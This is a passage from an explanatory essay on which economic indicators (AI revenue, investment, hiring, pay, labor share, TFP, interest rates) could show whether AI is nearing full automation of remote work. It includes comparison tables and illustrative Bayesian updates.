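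A related paper, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), finds, as Andrews and Farboodi summarize it, that yields fall around releases of closed models and rise around releases of models that anyone can download. That would make sense if investors thought downloadable models spread the gains more widely, but there are too few releases to rule out other explanations.

The drop in yields probably fades or gets offset later. If each of 30 releases had permanently lowered yields by a tenth of a percentage point, yields would be three points lower than without AI. That is hard to believe when real rates are still above their usual level. The study is good evidence that bond investors pay attention to AI, but it weakens the case for using interest rates as an indicator, because a forecaster who sees rates fall can't tell whether investors have become more or less confident that AI will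 transform the economy.

### Investment and expert forecasts

How much AI companies and their suppliers build reveals what they expect. Wachter and Wachter report in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025, and that forecasters expected about twice that in 2026. The firms would risk bankruptcy if profits did not grow to match. Wachter and Wachter calculate that the investment planned through 2027 makes sense if a boom raises productivity in the AI sector about 2.7-fold. They then consider a scenario in which each of two years has a 50 percent chance of another boom of the same size.

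If the equipment lasts five years and the owners want a return of 10 percent, a year's investment of $760 billion has to bring in about $200 billion a year after running costs. If the firms invested that much every year, they would eventually need about $1 trillion a year.

AI that only assists remote workers could plausibly earn twice that sum. Some of the spending also goes to advertising systems and ordinary cloud services. So the investment is strong evidence that executives expect AI revenue to keep growing, but weak evidence that they expect full automation. Each firm may be building partly because it fears losing customers to the others.

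Expert forecasts are useful because the question can name the exact milestone, but the answers depend on which milestone it names. Andrews and Farboodi found that some releases pushed back Metaculus forecasts of when one definition of general AI would be met, yet raised the forecast probability of human-level AI before 2040. Forecasters have also seen the same revenue and test results as everyone else, so counting both the revenue and a forecast that changed because of it would count the revenue twice.

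### Ten indicators compared

The next table shows roughly what each explanation implies between now and the end of 2028. If AI crosses a threshold after 2028, the jumps come later.

| Indicator | Missing abilities | Slow adoption | Near threshold | Research first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of AI revenue above $100 billion | Drops below 2x a year | Stays near 2x for years | Slows, then jumps | Slows, unless companies sell their best models |
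| Revenue outside coding | Grows slowly, mostly for assistance | Rises field by field | Jumps in many fields at once | Stays small at first |
| Revenue per unit of computing | Flat or falling | Rises gradually | Jumps | Falls as companies move chips to research |
| Whole projects and jobs AI can do | Far below human level | Near human level, well ahead of sales | Low, then near human level | High in AI research, lower elsewhere |
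| Hiring in remote jobs | Weak at most for beginners | Weakens slowly, then for older workers too | Drops at all ages | Normal outside AI companies |
| Pay in remote jobs | Keeps pace with other jobs | Slips slowly in some jobs | Unclear, then falls | Little change |
| Labor share | Continues its old drift | Falls somewhat faster | Falls sharply, after a delay | Little change |
| Adjusted TFP growth | Below 1% a year | Rises gradually | Jumps, after a delay | Little change |
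| Real interest rates | Little change | Rise slightly | Could move either way | Could move either way |
| Speed of AI research | Levels off | Could level off or rise | Could level off or rise | Keeps accelerating |

A second table shows how reliable each indicator is. The lag is a rough estimate of the time between a change in what AI can do and a visible change in the data.

| Indicator | Lag | Main confounder | Reading in late 2026 |
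|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of AI revenue above $100 billion | Months | Prices and wider use of old abilities | $131 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic, almost six times as much as a year earlier |
| Revenue outside coding | Months to two years | Subscriptions that staff barely use | Under $900 a year per non-coding user of Claude's business version |
| Revenue per unit of computing | Months | Chip shortages | Up about 3.6-fold at Anthropic in ten months, roughly flat for the industry |
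| Whole projects and jobs AI can do | None in tests, years in firms | Unrepresentative tasks | 15.8% of Remote Labor Index projects |
| Hiring in remote jobs | One to three years | Earlier overhiring and interest rates | Exposed workers aged 22 to 25 are 19% behind, with no gap for older workers |
| Pay in remote jobs | Several years | Remaining workers may become more valuable | No effect in Denmark through 2024 |
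| Labor share | Several years | Inflation and profits | 52.7%, a record low |
| Adjusted TFP growth | Several years | Errors in measuring how hard firms work | −0.4% over the year to mid-2026 |
| Real interest rates | Could move years ahead | Monetary policy and demand for safe assets | Elevated, but within the historical range |
| Speed of AI research | Moves ahead of the economy | New training methods | About doubled at Anthropic, with wide uncertainty |

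Data on total AI revenue is timely, but judging by growth curves fitted to past revenue, it may not clearly separate the views until 2028. If revenue is still doubling every year when it passes $500 billion, a forecast of gradual slowdown like Erdil's will be hard to defend. Even then, AI could be assisting people instead of replacing them.

Revenue outside coding is more useful because it shows whether success in programming carries over to other work. Anthropic's typical non-coding business user brings in less than a tenth of what an AI office worker might cost to run. If spending per user rose toward $10,000 in accounting, law and customer support, it would be hard to describe the product as just an assistant. But companies rarely publish these figures.

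Revenue per unit of computing is easy to misread because a few very valuable uses can bring in as much per chip as many ordinary jobs would. Anthropic's revenue per gigawatt has already reached half of what AI office workers might bring in if they were paid full human wages, yet its models can't replace most office workers.

Another reason pay is a poor indicator is that it can keep rising as AI takes over more of the work. In Nordhaus's simulation, wages grow ever faster during the singularity, even as workers' share of income shrinks toward zero. Rising pay for lawyers could mean that AI does little of their work, or that AI does most of it and has made the rest more valuable.

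Economic theory is clearer about the labor share. Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023) finds that fully automating production would robustly lower the labor share and dramatically raise growth. But fully automating production is a much bigger change than automating remote work.

### Why whole jobs matter more than tasks

The best single indicator is probably the replacement of whole jobs. In Trammell and Ho's conversation, Trammell gives an example from Pamela Mishkin of OpenAI that shows why counting tasks can mislead. Mishkin had to write him an email about the limits of a theory and then discuss it with him on a video call. AI could have done half of that job by writing the email, perhaps faster and better than she could. But she would then have had to study its wording before the call, so it was quicker to write the email herself.

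If much work is like this, test scores on separate tasks will rise for years before employers need fewer people. Trammell concludes that the economic effects could come later than a count of tasks suggests, and then more suddenly. He expects better forecasts once AI starts to eliminate entire categories of work, because researchers can then extrapolate from what has happened instead of guessing how far away full automation is.

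New firms could provide some of the earliest evidence. An old accounting firm may keep its staff because of habits, contracts and outdated software. A firm founded in 2027 has none of these, so if AI can do the work, it should be able to serve thousands of clients with a handful of employees. If such firms took customers from the old ones, slow adoption would explain why the old firms had not changed. Limits in AI's abilities would be the better explanation if founders kept trying but had to hire as many accountants as existing firms. The comparison works less well where the law requires a licensed person to check or sign the work.

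The ages of affected workers could also help tell the views apart. Trammell points out that experienced workers earn much more than beginners, largely because they have learned things that are not in books. He suggests that AI might first replace recent graduates and then, as it learns on the job, people with three years of experience and more. If the employment gap in exposed American jobs reached people in their thirties, a slump in hiring beginners would no longer explain it, and AI would probably have gained some of the learning ability that Patel finds missing.

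### A strong update and a weak one

Suppose that by the end of 2028, bookkeeping, customer support and graphic design each employ a quarter fewer people of all ages than in 2026, while customers buy as much of the work as before. The probability of this might be 0.30 if the near view is right (full automation within five years) and 0.02 if the far view is right (20 years or more). These numbers, like those in the next example, are illustrative.

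likelihood ratio for the near view = 0.30 ÷ 0.02 = 15

Someone who began at even odds would end at about 94:6 for the near view, and someone who began at 80:20 for the far view would end at about 79:21 for the near view.

If the jobs do not disappear, the evidence is much weaker, because they would probably survive this early even if the near view were right. The ratio in favor of the far view is then 0.98 ÷ 0.70, or 1.4, which moves even odds only to 58:42.

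Adjusted TFP could instead grow by less than 1 percent a year through 2028. We might give that outcome a probability of 0.85 on the far view and 0.60 on the near view. The near-view probability is still above one half because AI might not have spread through the economy by then.

likelihood ratio for the far view = 0.85 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 1.4

Even odds become 59:41. Someone who sees steady employment and weak TFP should not multiply the two ratios, because late automation would explain both.

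### Views that economic data cannot separate

Someone who expects AI to cross a threshold in three years and someone who expects it to take 30 can predict exactly the same revenue, hiring and productivity before it happens. Until then, no economic indicator can show whether AI is near the threshold or still lacks abilities it needs. Research on those abilities might. For example, an experiment in which a model learned an unfamiliar job over several months, as a new employee does, would be more informative than another year of sales figures.

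Outsiders may also be unable to tell whether AI still lacks abilities needed for full automation or has already automated AI research. If an AI company automates its research and keeps the resulting models to itself, its customers see only the older models. The company would want more chips, but so would a company that needed them to serve customers. Outsiders would have to rely on access like METR's, or on what the company chose to publish.

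A near threshold and automated research would be just as hard to tell apart once the new models went on sale. Revenue would jump and employment would fall in many occupations at once, whether human researchers or AI had found the missing ability. Only the company's records could show which of them had found it.
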